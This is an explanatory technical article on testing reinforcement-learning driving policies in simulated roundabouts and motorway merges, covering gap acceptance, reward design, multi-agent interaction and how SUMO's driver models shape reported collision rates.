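# Roundabouts and merges as a testbed for the safety of reinforcement learning in driving

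## Roundabouts, merges and learned driving policies

A roundabout is a circular junction in which traffic travels one way around a central island and entering drivers yield to those already on the circle. A motorway merge is the stretch where an on-ramp (a slip road, in Britain) runs beside the main carriageway and then ends, so every driver on it has to move into the main traffic. Most roundabouts and merges have no traffic lights, so drivers get through by judging the speed and spacing of other cars, and sometimes by getting another driver to slow down.

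Researchers use simulated roundabouts and merges to test self-driving cars that learn by reinforcement learning, a method in which software attempts a task many times and uses a numerical score to improve. A crash in simulation hurts nobody, so a test can include thousands of attempts. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about safety from the resulting crash counts.

### Entering, circling and leaving a roundabout

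Circular junctions are older than the rule that entering vehicles yield to those already in the circle. Older American rotaries gave priority to entering vehicles, and according to the US National Cooperative Highway Research Program's *Guide for Roundabouts* (2023), queues then formed inside the circle and blocked the entries upstream. Britain adopted the yield rule in 1966, and the modern roundabout descends from it. The modern roundabout's geometry also keeps cars to roughly 24 to 40 km/h.

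A driver approaching a roundabout slows, picks a lane and looks for a gap in the circulating traffic. Li, Temmen and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with Adjustable Interaction Intensity*, identify failure to yield at entry as a key factor in roundabout accidents. Once on the roundabout, the driver has to hold a lane while other cars enter and leave. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria*, give the example of a car bound for a middle exit on a two-lane roundabout. It can stay in the outer lane, which is generally safer, or move into the inner lane, which is shorter but exposes it to cars coming up from behind. To leave, a British driver signals left after passing the exit before the one wanted, under the rule in *Using roundabouts*.

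A driver waiting to enter a roundabout cannot rely too heavily on other drivers' turn signals. *Roundabouts*, a section of Britain's official Highway Code, warns that drivers on the roundabout may signal incorrectly or not at all. The waiting driver may not know that a car is leaving until it has turned off, and by then a usable gap may have passed. In heavy traffic, drivers also do not always follow the priority rule. According to NCHRP, circulating drivers sometimes adjust their spacing to let a car in, and entering drivers sometimes force them to yield. A self-driving car that assumed everyone followed the written rule would sometimes be wrong about who goes next.

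### Merging before the lane ends

The British rule for joining a motorway, in *Motorways 253 to 273*, is to give priority to traffic already there, match its speed and fit into the left-hand lane. The driver has to do all of this before the ramp runs out. A cautious driver can stop and wait at a roundabout entry, but one who stops near the end of a ramp must pull into fast traffic from a standstill, which takes a much larger gap than joining at speed. The driver therefore has to choose a speed and a gap together, because joining behind a lorry may mean slowing down, and getting ahead of it may mean accelerating hard.

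Tian and colleagues treat the end of the ramp as a fixed obstacle. They note that driving slowly and waiting for plenty of room is safer for the merging car but reduces the number of vehicles the ramp can carry. Traffic density also has a large effect on whether merges succeed. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (2026) tested controllers developed for intersections on a simulated highway merge, without retraining them. Two of them used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of how vehicles move. Both merged without failure in light and moderate traffic and succeeded in 83.3 to 87.8% of attempts in the hardest condition.

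### Gaps and gap acceptance

Traffic engineers call the time between two successive vehicles on the main road a gap. Gap acceptance is a driver's decision to enter one. In the classical model, each driver has a threshold, called the critical gap, and accepts any longer gap and rejects any shorter one. *Generalized gap acceptance models for unsignalized intersections* (Abhishek, Boon and Mandjes, 2018) starts from this model.

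The Federal Highway Administration's *Accelerating Roundabout Implementation in the United States* (2015) estimated the critical headway, a near-equivalent of the critical gap, at 19 single-lane entries to American roundabouts filmed in 2012. The site averages ranged from 3.3 to 6.5 seconds, with a weighted mean of 4.7 seconds over 2,742 observations. A car at 30 km/h travels about 39 metres in 4.7 seconds. The highest average is uncertain because it comes from a Colorado entry with only 15 observations. The lowest comes from Carmel, Indiana, which has unusually many roundabouts, so drivers there have had plenty of practice.

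Those figures are averages for places, but individual drivers at one entry also differ, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 seconds. Road layout affects the threshold too. Rodgers, Gbologah and Wei (2021), in *Evaluation of Factors Influencing Roundabout Performance*, tracked cars by drone at twelve roundabouts around Atlanta. In their statistical model, an extra lane of conflicting traffic added about 0.9 seconds to the gap drivers wanted, and a small roundabout (up to 38 metres across) added about 1.1 seconds. They suggest that drivers want more time when a scene looks complicated or risky. Their mean threshold was only 2.75 seconds, but they defined it as the gap that drivers accept half the time, and they caution against comparing it with figures from the federal method.

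A single fixed threshold therefore describes human drivers only roughly. Abhishek and colleagues extend the classical model to cover impatience, different types of driver, and several cars using one long gap. Some software still uses the simpler idea. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes how SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source simulator that moves each vehicle in a road network individually, can handle junctions without signals using a time-based gap rule.

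### Reinforcement learning through one merge

A self-driving car could follow a fixed rule for which gaps to enter, or it could use reinforcement learning to learn a rule through practice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning set-up for highway driving and extends it to on-ramp merging. The tests run in CARLA, a driving simulator, with at least four other vehicles near the ego vehicle, the one under test.

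At each time step the software receives an observation made up of 29 numbers. Five describe the ego vehicle (its position along and across the road, its speed in each of those directions, and its heading), and twenty give the same facts about the cars ahead and behind in its own lane and in the next one. The last four give the ego vehicle's current lane, target lane and desired speed, and whether it is close to the line between lanes. All 29 come directly from the simulator's records rather than from cameras or radar, so the test leaves out errors of perception.

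In this design, the ego vehicle then takes one of five actions: speed up, hold speed, slow down, change lane left or change lane right. The policy is the learned rule that turns an observation into an action. An episode is one attempt at the merge, ending in success, a collision or a time limit. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead uses an acceleration as the action, allows speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second, and has the merging car deal with four vehicles ahead of it and four behind in the target lane.

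After each action comes a reward, a number that scores what just happened. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected total reward over an episode:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is an average over the traffic the car might meet, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

As an invented example of maximising this sum, suppose a completed merge earns 1 point, a collision loses 10, each second on the ramp loses 0.05, and γ is 1. The ego vehicle can take a tight gap now, with probability p of a collision, or wait five seconds for a gap with no risk of collision. Going now has an expected score of (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p, and waiting scores 0.75. Going now scores higher when p is below about 2.3%, so a perfectly trained policy would take the tight gap at a 2% risk of collision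 to save five seconds.

The trade in that case follows from the designer's numbers, not from a malfunction. Raising the collision penalty to 1,000 lowers the acceptable risk to about one in 4,000, but it can also stop the car from merging. If the time limit is 60 seconds and every available gap carries a risk above 0.4%, the car scores highest by waiting on the ramp until the episode ends.

Published rewards combine several terms. In *Safe, Efficient, Comfort, and Energy-saving Automated Driving through Roundabout*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023) trained policies in highway-env, a Python library of simulated driving tasks. Their reward gave weights of 0.6 to safety, 0.25 to efficiency, 0.1 to comfort and 0.05 to energy use, and added a point for reaching the right exit. Most of the safety term depends on time-to-collision (TTC), the seconds until two vehicles would touch if both kept their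 present motion. The formula, 1 − 3/TTC, gives 0.5 at six seconds, zero at three and −2 at one, so a policy can lose points for a near miss as well as for a crash.

Two families of training method recur in this literature. A value-based method such as the deep Q-network (DQN) trains a neural network to estimate the total future reward from each available action, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. A policy-gradient method such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy network directly. It makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and it limits how much each update can change the policy.

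Both differ from imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce the actions experts took in recorded situations (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*). Imitation learning needs good recordings, whereas reinforcement learning can do without them but needs a reward that captures what the designers want and simulated traffic that reacts believably.

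### Three meanings of safety

Papers on these manoeuvres use the word "safe" for properties that have surprisingly little to do with one another.

One safety goal is a low number of collisions during training. A DQN in training usually takes some random actions, because otherwise it would never learn what the alternatives lead to. Some of those random actions can cause collisions. In the roundabout experiments by Yuan and colleagues, average reward levelled off after about 300 episodes with the fastest of three algorithms and nearly 2,300 with the slowest. Collisions in these simulations only used up computing time, but they would matter enormously if the same learning took place in a physical car.

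Safety can also mean that the trained policy seldom crashes. To measure this, researchers stop training, run new episodes and count collisions. Tian and colleagues describe collision frequency as the main measure of driving safety. With few runs, this count can miss rare crashes. Yuan and colleagues tested each algorithm 50 times, which is enough to detect a policy that crashes in a fifth of its attempts but will usually miss one that crashes once in a thousand. A collision rate should also be reported with a success rate, because a car that never leaves the ramp avoids collisions without completing the merge.

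The strictest meaning of safety is a guarantee that the vehicle never enters a specified set of states. Yan and colleagues, for example, define a safe following distance as the spacing at which a car can still avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as possible. For two cars travelling at 90 km/h, with a reaction time of one second, this distance is 25 metres if both can brake equally hard. It rises to about 38 metres if the car in front can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the one behind only at 6. A proof that the following car always keeps a safe distance therefore depends on the assumed braking and reaction times, and it does not cover a car that swerves in from the side. Adding a penalty to the reward gives no such guarantee because, as Yan and colleagues note, methods that enforce limits through penalties can still permit violations, especially early in training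 or when conditions differ from those in training.

A driving policy can be safe during training but not afterwards, or the reverse. One policy may crash hundreds of times while learning and drive well afterwards. Another may avoid crashes during training because a separate component kept overriding its actions, then crash as soon as that component is removed.

Much of the dispute over roundabout and merge tests is about which kind of safety to pursue and what evidence to accept for it. Some researchers put the limits outside the policy, in a safety layer that blocks or corrects actions it classes as dangerous. Others expect a policy to learn safe driving by itself if the simulated traffic is varied enough. A third group values the simulations mainly for showing how rewards go wrong, including through reward hacking, where a policy earns a high score by behaving in ways its designers did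 not want. The most sceptical researchers trust no collision rate until somebody has measured the rare events. Li and colleagues give one reason for this caution when they note that safety-critical interactions are infrequent in recordings of ordinary driving. They therefore built a generator to produce near-critical roundabout encounters on demand. These positions are compatible, since a team could train in varied traffic, check the reward for loopholes, add a safety layer and then estimate how often the whole system still crashes. That estimate would not apply to the policy without its safety layer.

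## Why interaction between vehicles is hard to learn

At a roundabout or a merge, a policy has to deal with drivers whose intentions are hidden, who react to the ego vehicle, and who want some of the same road space. In some training set-ups the other cars are learning too, so their behavior changes while the policy is still adapting to it.

### Hidden intentions

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting at a roundabout entry. It can accelerate at 2 m/s² and must travel 15 metres to clear the conflict point, where its path meets that of the circulating traffic. Covering a distance d from rest at acceleration a takes √(2d/a) seconds, which here is about 3.9. A circulating car is approaching at a steady 8 m/s. If it is 40 metres from the conflict point when the ego vehicle sets off, it arrives after 5.0 seconds, 1.1 seconds after the ego vehicle has cleared. If it is 30 metres away, it arrives after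 3.75 seconds, just before the ego vehicle has cleared.

The 30-metre gap is usable only if the circulating car turns off before the conflict point or slows down. Light braking would be enough, since a driver who reacted after one second and then braked at about 1.2 m/s² would arrive a second after the ego vehicle had gone. But the ego vehicle cannot observe what the driver is about to do. At 30 metres, a car that will exit, one that will brake and one that will do neither can all have the same position and speed.

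Waiting for a 40-metre gap is safe here, but in heavy traffic a policy that does so may never get to enter. If the policy instead accepts every 30-metre gap, it crashes whenever the other driver neither exits nor brakes. Under the invented rewards used earlier for a merge, entering has a higher expected reward than waiting five seconds only if the other driver is at least 97.7% likely to make room. Changing the distance threshold makes one of these failures less likely and the other more likely, because the policy can't tell from distance what the other driver intends to do.

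In *Intelligent Roundabout Insertion using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Capasso, Bacchiani and Molinari (2020) measured this trade-off in their own simulator. They compared a learned policy with a rule that let the ego vehicle enter a three-entry roundabout once other cars were at least a set distance away. Each row of the table averages 9,000 episodes, with at most four, six or eight other cars.

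| Entry method | Entered safely | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25-metre rule | 45.6% | 0% | 54.4% |
| 20-metre rule | 73.2% | 0.2% | 26.6% |
| 15-metre rule | 83.1% | 1.2% | 15.7% |
| 10-metre rule | 78.3% | 10.0% | 11.7% |
| Learned policy | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0% |

The learned policy crashed about as often as the 15-metre rule, so its only advantage was avoiding long waits. One of its three outputs was "caution", which made the car creep forward to see whether an approaching driver would let it in. The comparison somewhat favours the learned policy because it had trained on this roundabout among the same kind of simulated drivers.

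### Predicting who will leave

One response to hidden intentions is to estimate them. *Optimizing roundabout management via deep reinforcement learning with safety and comfort constraints* (Nadar and Härri, 2025) trains a logistic regression to predict whether a circulating car will leave the roundabout before it reaches the ego vehicle. The regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Its features are the car's distance from the centre of the roundabout, the angle between its heading and the curve of the lane, and the distance along the arc to its next exit. A car in the outer lane, pointing slightly outwards and close to an exit, gets a high exit probability.

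On a two-lane roundabout in CARLA, with exits about 40 metres apart, the estimate stayed ambiguous until a car was roughly 15 metres from its exit. If the exit in the worked example lies 10 metres before the conflict point, the circulating car is 20 metres from the exit when the ego vehicle first has to decide, and the estimate becomes clear about 0.6 seconds later. If another car is following, that wait could use up more than half of a 1.1-second margin.

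Nadar and Härri feed the exit probability into a PPO policy that controls throttle and brake, so that cars likely to exit have less influence on its decisions. The method assumes that nearby cars broadcast their position, speed and heading by radio. From episode 600, the reward also penalised entering under risky conditions. Total reward fell, then recovered over about 800 episodes, which suggests that the policy learned to yield. Nadar and Härri report curves of reward, speed and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) but no collision rate, so it is unclear how much the exit estimate improved safety.

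*ROSA-RL* (Schlamp, Gerner and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on drone recordings of a single-lane roundabout. The network uses the last three seconds of every road user's motion to predict whether the conflict zone will be occupied in each of the next five seconds. It correctly predicted 94% of the occupied moments one second ahead, but only 55% five seconds ahead. At five seconds, 37% of its predictions that the zone would be occupied were wrong.

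Five-second forecasts that weak would be dangerous if the policy treated them as certain, so ROSA-RL also gives it a confidence value. Predicted scores of 0.55 and 0.95 both count as "occupied", but the policy receives a confidence of 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Starting about 42 metres out, the policy picks a new speed every second, aiming to arrive when the zone is free.

The researchers rebuilt 200 recorded scenes in SUMO, half of which would normally force the ego vehicle to stop. In that half, ROSA-RL cut stops by 80%, compared with 60% for an older method that calculated speeds from predicted trajectories. A version of the learned policy without the confidence measure cut stops by 52%, and one given the true future occupancy cut them by 80%. Adding the confidence measure therefore reduced stops about as much as having a perfect forecast. However, in the other 100 scenes,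 where no stop was necessary, travel time rose by 7.5% with the confidence measure and 2.5% without it.

Schlamp and colleagues treat a reduction in stops as an indirect sign of safety and do not report collisions. Their simulation reproduces the occupancy from the recordings, so it mainly tests prediction and provides little evidence about whether the ego vehicle can get another driver to make room.

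### Drivers who react

In dense traffic, a car may be able to merge only by getting another driver to make room. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) simulates a merge in which cars move at about 5 m/s, sometimes less than 2 metres apart, which is too close for another car to fit between them. If the merging car is programmed to assume that the others won't respond to it, it will never find a usable gap and will stay stopped.

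Their simulated drivers do react. Each has a cooperation level c between 0 and 1, and compares the time it needs to reach the merge point with the time the ramp car needs. The driver makes room if

ramp car's time < c × own time.

Suppose the ramp car is 4 seconds away and the main-road car is 5 seconds away. Drivers with c above 0.8 will yield. If the ramp car speeds up so that it is 3 seconds away, drivers with c above 0.6 will also yield. Speeding up can therefore create the gap the ego vehicle needs. It can also cause a crash, because a driver with c = 0 ignores the ramp car until it reaches the merge point.

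The ego vehicle can only estimate c from how a driver moves. The software keeps a probability that each nearby driver is cooperative and updates it by Bayes' rule. If the probability starts at 50% and the driver then slows down in a way that is three times as likely from a cooperative driver as from an uncooperative one, it rises to 75%. A second such observation raises it to 90%. Bouton and colleagues found that a policy given these probabilities performed better than standard reinforcement learning and got stuck less often than a method that planned each merge as it happened.

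It is hard to train a policy to negotiate with other drivers. A policy trained from the start in dense traffic learned to sit still on the ramp. The reward was 1 for completing the merge, −1 for a collision and 0 for waiting. Early in training, a policy chooses actions at random, and in dense traffic this is much more likely to cause a crash than a merge, so waiting scores better on average. But a policy that always waits gets no experience of other drivers letting it in. Starting the training in sparser traffic, where early attempts sometimes succeeded, avoided this problem.

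The opposite failure also occurs. In the roundabout experiments by Capasso and colleagues, one of three training algorithms produced a policy that entered every time, whatever the traffic. Such a policy can collect a fair amount of reward if enough other drivers brake.

### The merge as a game

Even if each driver knew exactly how the other would respond, they would still have to settle who goes first. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng and Gu, 2024) studies a merge in which one learning car drives on the main road and another has to join from the ramp. The first to cross a finish line gets 10 points and the second gets 5. Each car also earns 2 points for keeping its speed within a set range, and a crash has a cost of 5.

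These numbers give a simple game if each car chooses once, either to go or to yield. This assumes that a car earns the speed bonus once, by going without a crash, and that neither car finishes if both yield. In each cell, the main-road car's payoff comes first.

| | Ramp car goes | Ramp car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road car goes | −5, −5 | 12, 5 |
| Main-road car yields | 5, 12 | 0, 0 |

If the main-road car goes and the ramp car yields, neither can gain by changing its action alone. The ramp car would get −5 instead of 5 by going, and the main-road car would get 0 instead of 12 by yielding. Game theorists call such a stable outcome a Nash equilibrium. The table is symmetric, so the outcome in which the ramp car goes and the main-road car yields is just as stable.

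The cars can crash when they disagree about which outcome applies. If each expects the other to yield, both go and both lose 5, even though each has chosen the best response to what it expected. If each expects the other to go, both yield and nobody moves. In a third equilibrium, each car chooses at random and goes with probability 6/11, so both go and crash in about 30% of encounters.

Priority rules exist largely to settle in advance who goes first, but drivers also judge this from the situation. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023), pairs of people controlled the speeds of two merging cars. The cars' relative speed and projected spacing were good predictors of who would go first, and drivers partly decided the order from what they saw before the interaction began. A policy that fails to account for the expectations drivers form this way can misjudge a situation that two humans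 would find obvious.

Zheng and Gu remove the ambiguity by making one car the leader. The leader chooses first, taking into account how the follower will respond, and the follower sees that choice before making its own. In the table, if the main-road car leads, the only outcome left is that it goes and the ramp car yields. After training in highway-env, their method had no collisions in the merge, while an earlier leader-and-follower method crashed about 10% of the time. Results for a roundabout were similar.

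Both methods had a leader and a follower, so the order of play cannot explain the difference between them. Zheng and Gu's main addition was a separate estimate of future collision costs, with a limit that each car's actions must stay within. The set-up also assumes that the follower learns what the leader has chosen, but a human driver on a ramp doesn't have this information and hasn't agreed to follow anyone.

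*Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what happens when that assumption fails. It used two game-based planners as baselines on a two-lane roundabout simulated in MATLAB. With four automated cars, a leader-and-follower planner had a collision rate of 16% and a Nash planner 11%. With four simulated human drivers added, the rates rose to 33% and 29%. Doubling the number of cars may explain some of that rise. It also creates more pairs of cars that have to settle which goes first, as in the double merge studied by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, where vehicles from two roads may need to cross into each other's lanes.

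### Drivers who reason more deeply

A policy's choices depend on the assumptions about other drivers that it learned in training. Level-k reasoning models drivers with different assumptions. A level-0 driver follows a fixed rule. A level-1 driver makes the best response to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver makes the best response to level-1 drivers, and so on.

Deeper reasoning about other drivers can make a driver more aggressive. *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2018) starts with a level-0 driver, who treats other vehicles as stationary obstacles and so drives aggressively. A level-1 driver expects this and gives way. A level-2 driver expects level-1 drivers to give way, and so drives aggressively again. In the paper's payoff table, two level-2 drivers would both go and crash, while two level-1 drivers would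 both wait. The controller therefore uses the other car's actions to keep updating the probability that the other driver is the aggressive type.

Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues trained policies using level-k drivers in *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2020). In their simulator, the ego vehicle has to leave a lane blocked by a stopped car and move into the next lane, where traffic is slow and gaps range from 1 to 6 metres. Each policy trained in traffic that mixed all the lower levels. Policies at levels 1, 3 and 5 learned to change lane, and those at levels 2 and 4 learned to stay in lane. They then tested the policies in traffic of every level, with 50 cars and 500 simulations for each combination of policy and traffic level.

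The level-1 policy, which is essentially ordinary reinforcement learning among rule-following cars, did worse when the other drivers reasoned more deeply. The level-3 and level-5 policies did better in that traffic, even among drivers of levels they had not met in training. They performed similarly to each other, so most of the benefit came from the first few levels of reasoning. All three lane-changing policies succeeded more than 90% of the time but crashed in more than 2% of runs, and Bouton and colleagues say that none of them learned to drive safely.

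A level-1 policy that seems fairly safe in the traffic it trained with can crash far more often in other traffic. *Act to Reason* (Köprülü and Yıldız, 2021) simulated a merge based on recordings from Interstate 80 in California, with 4 to 28 vehicles and 1,050 episodes per test. The level-1 policy crashed in 1.5% of episodes among the level-0 cars it had trained with, 20.7% among other level-1 cars, and 37.1% in a mixture of levels 0 to 3.

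The two studies' results probably differ partly because Bouton and colleagues built car-following into the ego vehicle's controls. The vehicle braked automatically for a car ahead, using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula that sets acceleration from speed, gap and closing speed. Köprülü and Yıldız's policy had to learn car-following, and nearly 90% of its crashes in mixed traffic were into the car in front. The policy seems to have relied on how level-0 cars drive in general, not only on how they behave at the merge.

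Köprülü and Yıldız also trained a policy that chooses every half second which level to use, and it crashed in only 1.5% of episodes in mixed traffic. But it had also trained in mixed traffic, so the low crash rate may be due as much to familiar traffic as to the ability to switch levels.

### Several learners at once

In level-k training, only one policy learns at a time and the rest stay fixed. If several cars learn together, each faces a problem called non-stationarity, which means that the consequences of its actions change during training. Write s for the current traffic situation, a for the ego vehicle's action and b for the other car's action. The chance that the situation becomes s′ is then

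P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_other(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The last term describes physics and stays the same, but the left-hand side changes whenever the other car's policy, π_other, changes. Experience from an hour ago may therefore reflect a policy the other car no longer follows.

The merge game shows how this can upset learning. If the ramp car yields 90% of the time, going is worth 12 × 0.9 − 5 × 0.1 = 10.3 points to the main-road car and yielding is worth 0.5, so the main-road car learns to go. But if the ramp car has meanwhile become bolder and yields only 40% of the time, going is worth 1.8 points and yielding is worth 3, so the main-road car has learned the wrong action. If it switches to yielding, the ramp car has a reason to become bolder still, and if both adjust at once, they can keep overshooting each other.

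*Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) deals with this partly by training in two stages. A policy first learns to merge among cars that strictly follow priority rules. Eight cars then continue learning together, all running that policy but with different degrees of cooperativeness. The second stage also adds a centralised critic, a network that scores actions during training using information about what every car is doing. With that information, the critic can account for changes in the results that come from another car behaving differently.

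The researchers tested each version in 100 random scenarios in their own simulator. The policy from the first stage succeeded in 93, and the policy from both stages succeeded in all 100. Under a stricter standard, which also required that no car incur a penalty (for making another car brake hard, for example), the successes fell to 64 and 95. Training all the cars together from the start, for the same total number of episodes, produced 77 successes, 23 of which met the stricter standard. Cars seem to learn to negotiate with each other much more easily once they can drive.

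The perfect score should be treated with some caution because the other cars in the test were running copies of the same fully trained policy. Hu and colleagues say that the policy's safety cannot be fully guaranteed in real traffic. Large-scale self-play uses far more varied experience to reduce a policy's dependence on other cars behaving in familiar ways.

### What roundabouts add

Most of these difficulties arise at any merge, but a roundabout makes several of them worse. First, everyone is driving on a curve. A car at 8 m/s on a circle of radius 20 metres covers 24 metres in three seconds and turns through about 69 degrees. A prediction that it will continue in a straight line is wrong by nearly 14 metres. Time-to-collision can therefore be badly misleading if the software calculates it as if cars move in straight lines.

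Traffic also joins and leaves at several places. In *An Uncertainty-Weighted Decision Transformer for Navigation in Dense, Complex Driving Scenarios* (2025), the ego vehicle enters a simulated four-arm roundabout from the south and leaves to the north. Cars from the west may take either circulating lane, and others are already exiting. Adding vehicles shrinks the gaps and makes it harder to judge which are usable.

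In a two-lane roundabout, the ego vehicle has to predict which lane each driver will use as well as which exit. A car in the inner lane has to cross the outer one to leave. Lin and colleagues treat the behavior of outer-lane drivers as 2.3 times as uncertain as that of inner-lane drivers, because outer-lane drivers have more room to move sideways and can exit more freely. This figure is an assumption based on geometry, not a measurement. The exit predictor by Nadar and Härri covers only the outer lane, and ROSA-RL covers a single-lane roundabout, so neither addresses the full two-lane problem.

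A merge is usually over once the car has joined, but a trip through a roundabout can involve four conflicts: an entry, a lane change, a car joining from the next arm and an exit across another lane. If each carried an independent 1% risk of collision, the risk for the whole trip would be 3.9%, and a test that stopped at the entry would miss most of it.

Road layouts also vary. When Capasso and colleagues tested their policy on a roundabout with a different shape and number of entries, its crash rate rose from 1.1% to 8.5%. The new roundabout was also larger and held up to 20 other cars instead of 8, so the shape may not be the only cause, but the researchers concluded that training needed a wider range of roundabouts.

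## How SUMO and other simulators stage a test

Capasso and colleagues used their own simulator for their roundabout tests, and Hu and colleagues used their own for merges. Other researchers save a lot of work by starting from a shared simulator such as SUMO, but several of SUMO's default settings can change how many collisions a study reports.

Employees of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) started SUMO in 2001. It joined the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software, in 2018, but DLR staff still do most of the development, according to SUMO's project page. Early uses included forecasting traffic in Cologne during the Pope's 2005 visit. Such a forecast needs realistic queues and journey times but not crashes, and SUMO's standard drivers rarely crash.

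### One time step

SUMO advances in time steps, each one second long unless the user chooses otherwise. A separate program can control a car through TraCI (Traffic Control Interface), a connection for reading the state of the simulation and sending commands. Suppose the ego vehicle is on a ramp at 10 m/s and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. One step then goes like this:

1. The program running the policy reads the positions and speeds of the ego vehicle and its neighbours, as they stood at the end of the previous step.
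2. The policy picks an action. If the action is to accelerate at 1 m/s², the program sends SUMO a new speed of 10.1 m/s. It can also request a lane change.
3. SUMO works out what every other car will do. A car-following model sets a speed that suits the car ahead, and right-of-way rules hold back cars that must yield at a junction. A lane-changing model moves cars over to follow their route, go faster, let somebody in or keep right.
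4. SUMO moves all the cars, and the program reads the new state and calculates the reward.

According to the *TraCI* page of SUMO's documentation, the simulation waits after each step until the program requests the next one. A policy that needs half a second to compute an action is therefore not penalised for the delay in the test. A physical car at 10 m/s would travel 5 metres in that time.

The simulated drivers all choose their speeds at once, using positions from the previous step, so their reaction time is at least one step. SUMO's default step is one second, which is a plausible reaction time for a person. With steps of 0.1 seconds, every driver reacts almost instantly unless the researcher also sets drivers to make decisions less often.

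SUMO has no built-in rewards or training episodes. *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) connects it to standard reinforcement learning software. Flow divides a test into parts such as the road network, the vehicles, what each vehicle can observe, and the measurements that make up the reward. A researcher can change one part and keep the others, for example by moving the same cars from a ring road to a merge or an imported street map. During training, Flow sends the policy's actions through TraCI, calculates the reward and resets the simulation after each episode.

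Wu and colleagues were trying to reduce congestion, not crashes. In their main experiment, one car driven by a learned policy shared a ring road with 21 simulated human drivers. The reward rose with the average speed of all the vehicles and fell with acceleration. Other researchers later used Flow's on-ramp merge to study reward hacking.

### How the other drivers brake

The 21 human drivers in that experiment followed the IDM. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced the model and used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. They restricted it to a single lane with no lane changes. It sets a driver's acceleration as follows:

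acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the closing speed. The desired gap, s\*, starts from a minimum gap s₀ and grows with the closing speed and with the time headway T, the number of seconds the driver likes to stay behind the car ahead. The driver's maximum acceleration is a, and b is the driver's comfortable braking.

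Take a driver on the main road doing 10 m/s who would like to do 15. Let the minimum gap be 2 metres, the time headway 1.5 seconds, the maximum acceleration 1 m/s² and the comfortable braking 1.5 m/s². With nobody ahead, the driver accelerates at 0.8 m/s². The ego vehicle then merges 10 metres in front at 8 m/s. The desired gap becomes 2 + 15 + 8.2 = 25.2 metres, about 2.5 times the actual gap, and the acceleration becomes

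1 × [1 − 0.2 − 6.3] = −5.5 m/s².

The driver goes from gentle acceleration to very hard braking with no delay. Hardly any of this braking is necessary, because slowing at 0.2 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision if the ego vehicle holds its speed. The formula produces hard braking because the gap is so much shorter than the driver wants. Under the typical settings that Wu and colleagues list, with a headway of 1 second and a desired speed of 30 m/s, the same merge causes braking of only 3.1 m/s². So a study that judges a policy by how hard it makes other drivers brake is partly measuring the settings of the human-driver model.

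The IDM is designed to brake harder than necessary in an emergency. If a driver approaching a stationary obstacle has to slow at 3 m/s² to stop in time, and comfortable braking is 1.5 m/s², the model brakes at about 6 m/s² and eases off as the danger passes. Treiber and colleagues say that drivers in the model "overreact in emergency situations", and this keeps the model free of collisions.

Such a quick response can prevent a collision in a merge that should have failed. If the ego vehicle pulls in only 5 metres ahead, at 4 m/s, the formula gives a required braking rate of 68 m/s², which no car can manage. SUMO's *Car-Following-Models* gives a default emergency braking limit of 9 m/s² for passenger cars, which is still enough to avoid a collision if braking begins at once. The driver behind eliminates the 6 m/s closing speed in about 0.7 seconds and ends up 3 metres behind the ego vehicle.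 A person who took one second to react would have hit it after 0.83 seconds, before braking at all.

The simulation would count this merge as a success. If the reward has no penalty for making other drivers brake, the policy may also learn to pull out like this. In ordinary car-following, by contrast, IDM drivers change speed more gently than people do. *CARL* (2024) found that they mostly kept their accelerations within 0.5 m/s², against up to 3 m/s² in recordings from an American motorway.

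SUMO's default car-following model is a different one, named after Stefan Krauß. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO's Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, describe how it limits each car to a safe speed. A speed v is safe if

v²/(2b) + vτ ≤ V²/(2B) + g.

The left side is the following car's braking distance, at deceleration b, plus the distance it covers in its time headway τ. The right side is the braking distance of the car ahead, travelling at speed V and braking at B, plus the gap g between them. If the car ahead is travelling at 8 m/s with a gap of 10 metres, and both cars can brake at 4.5 m/s², a follower with a one-second headway may drive at up to about 8.7 m/s.

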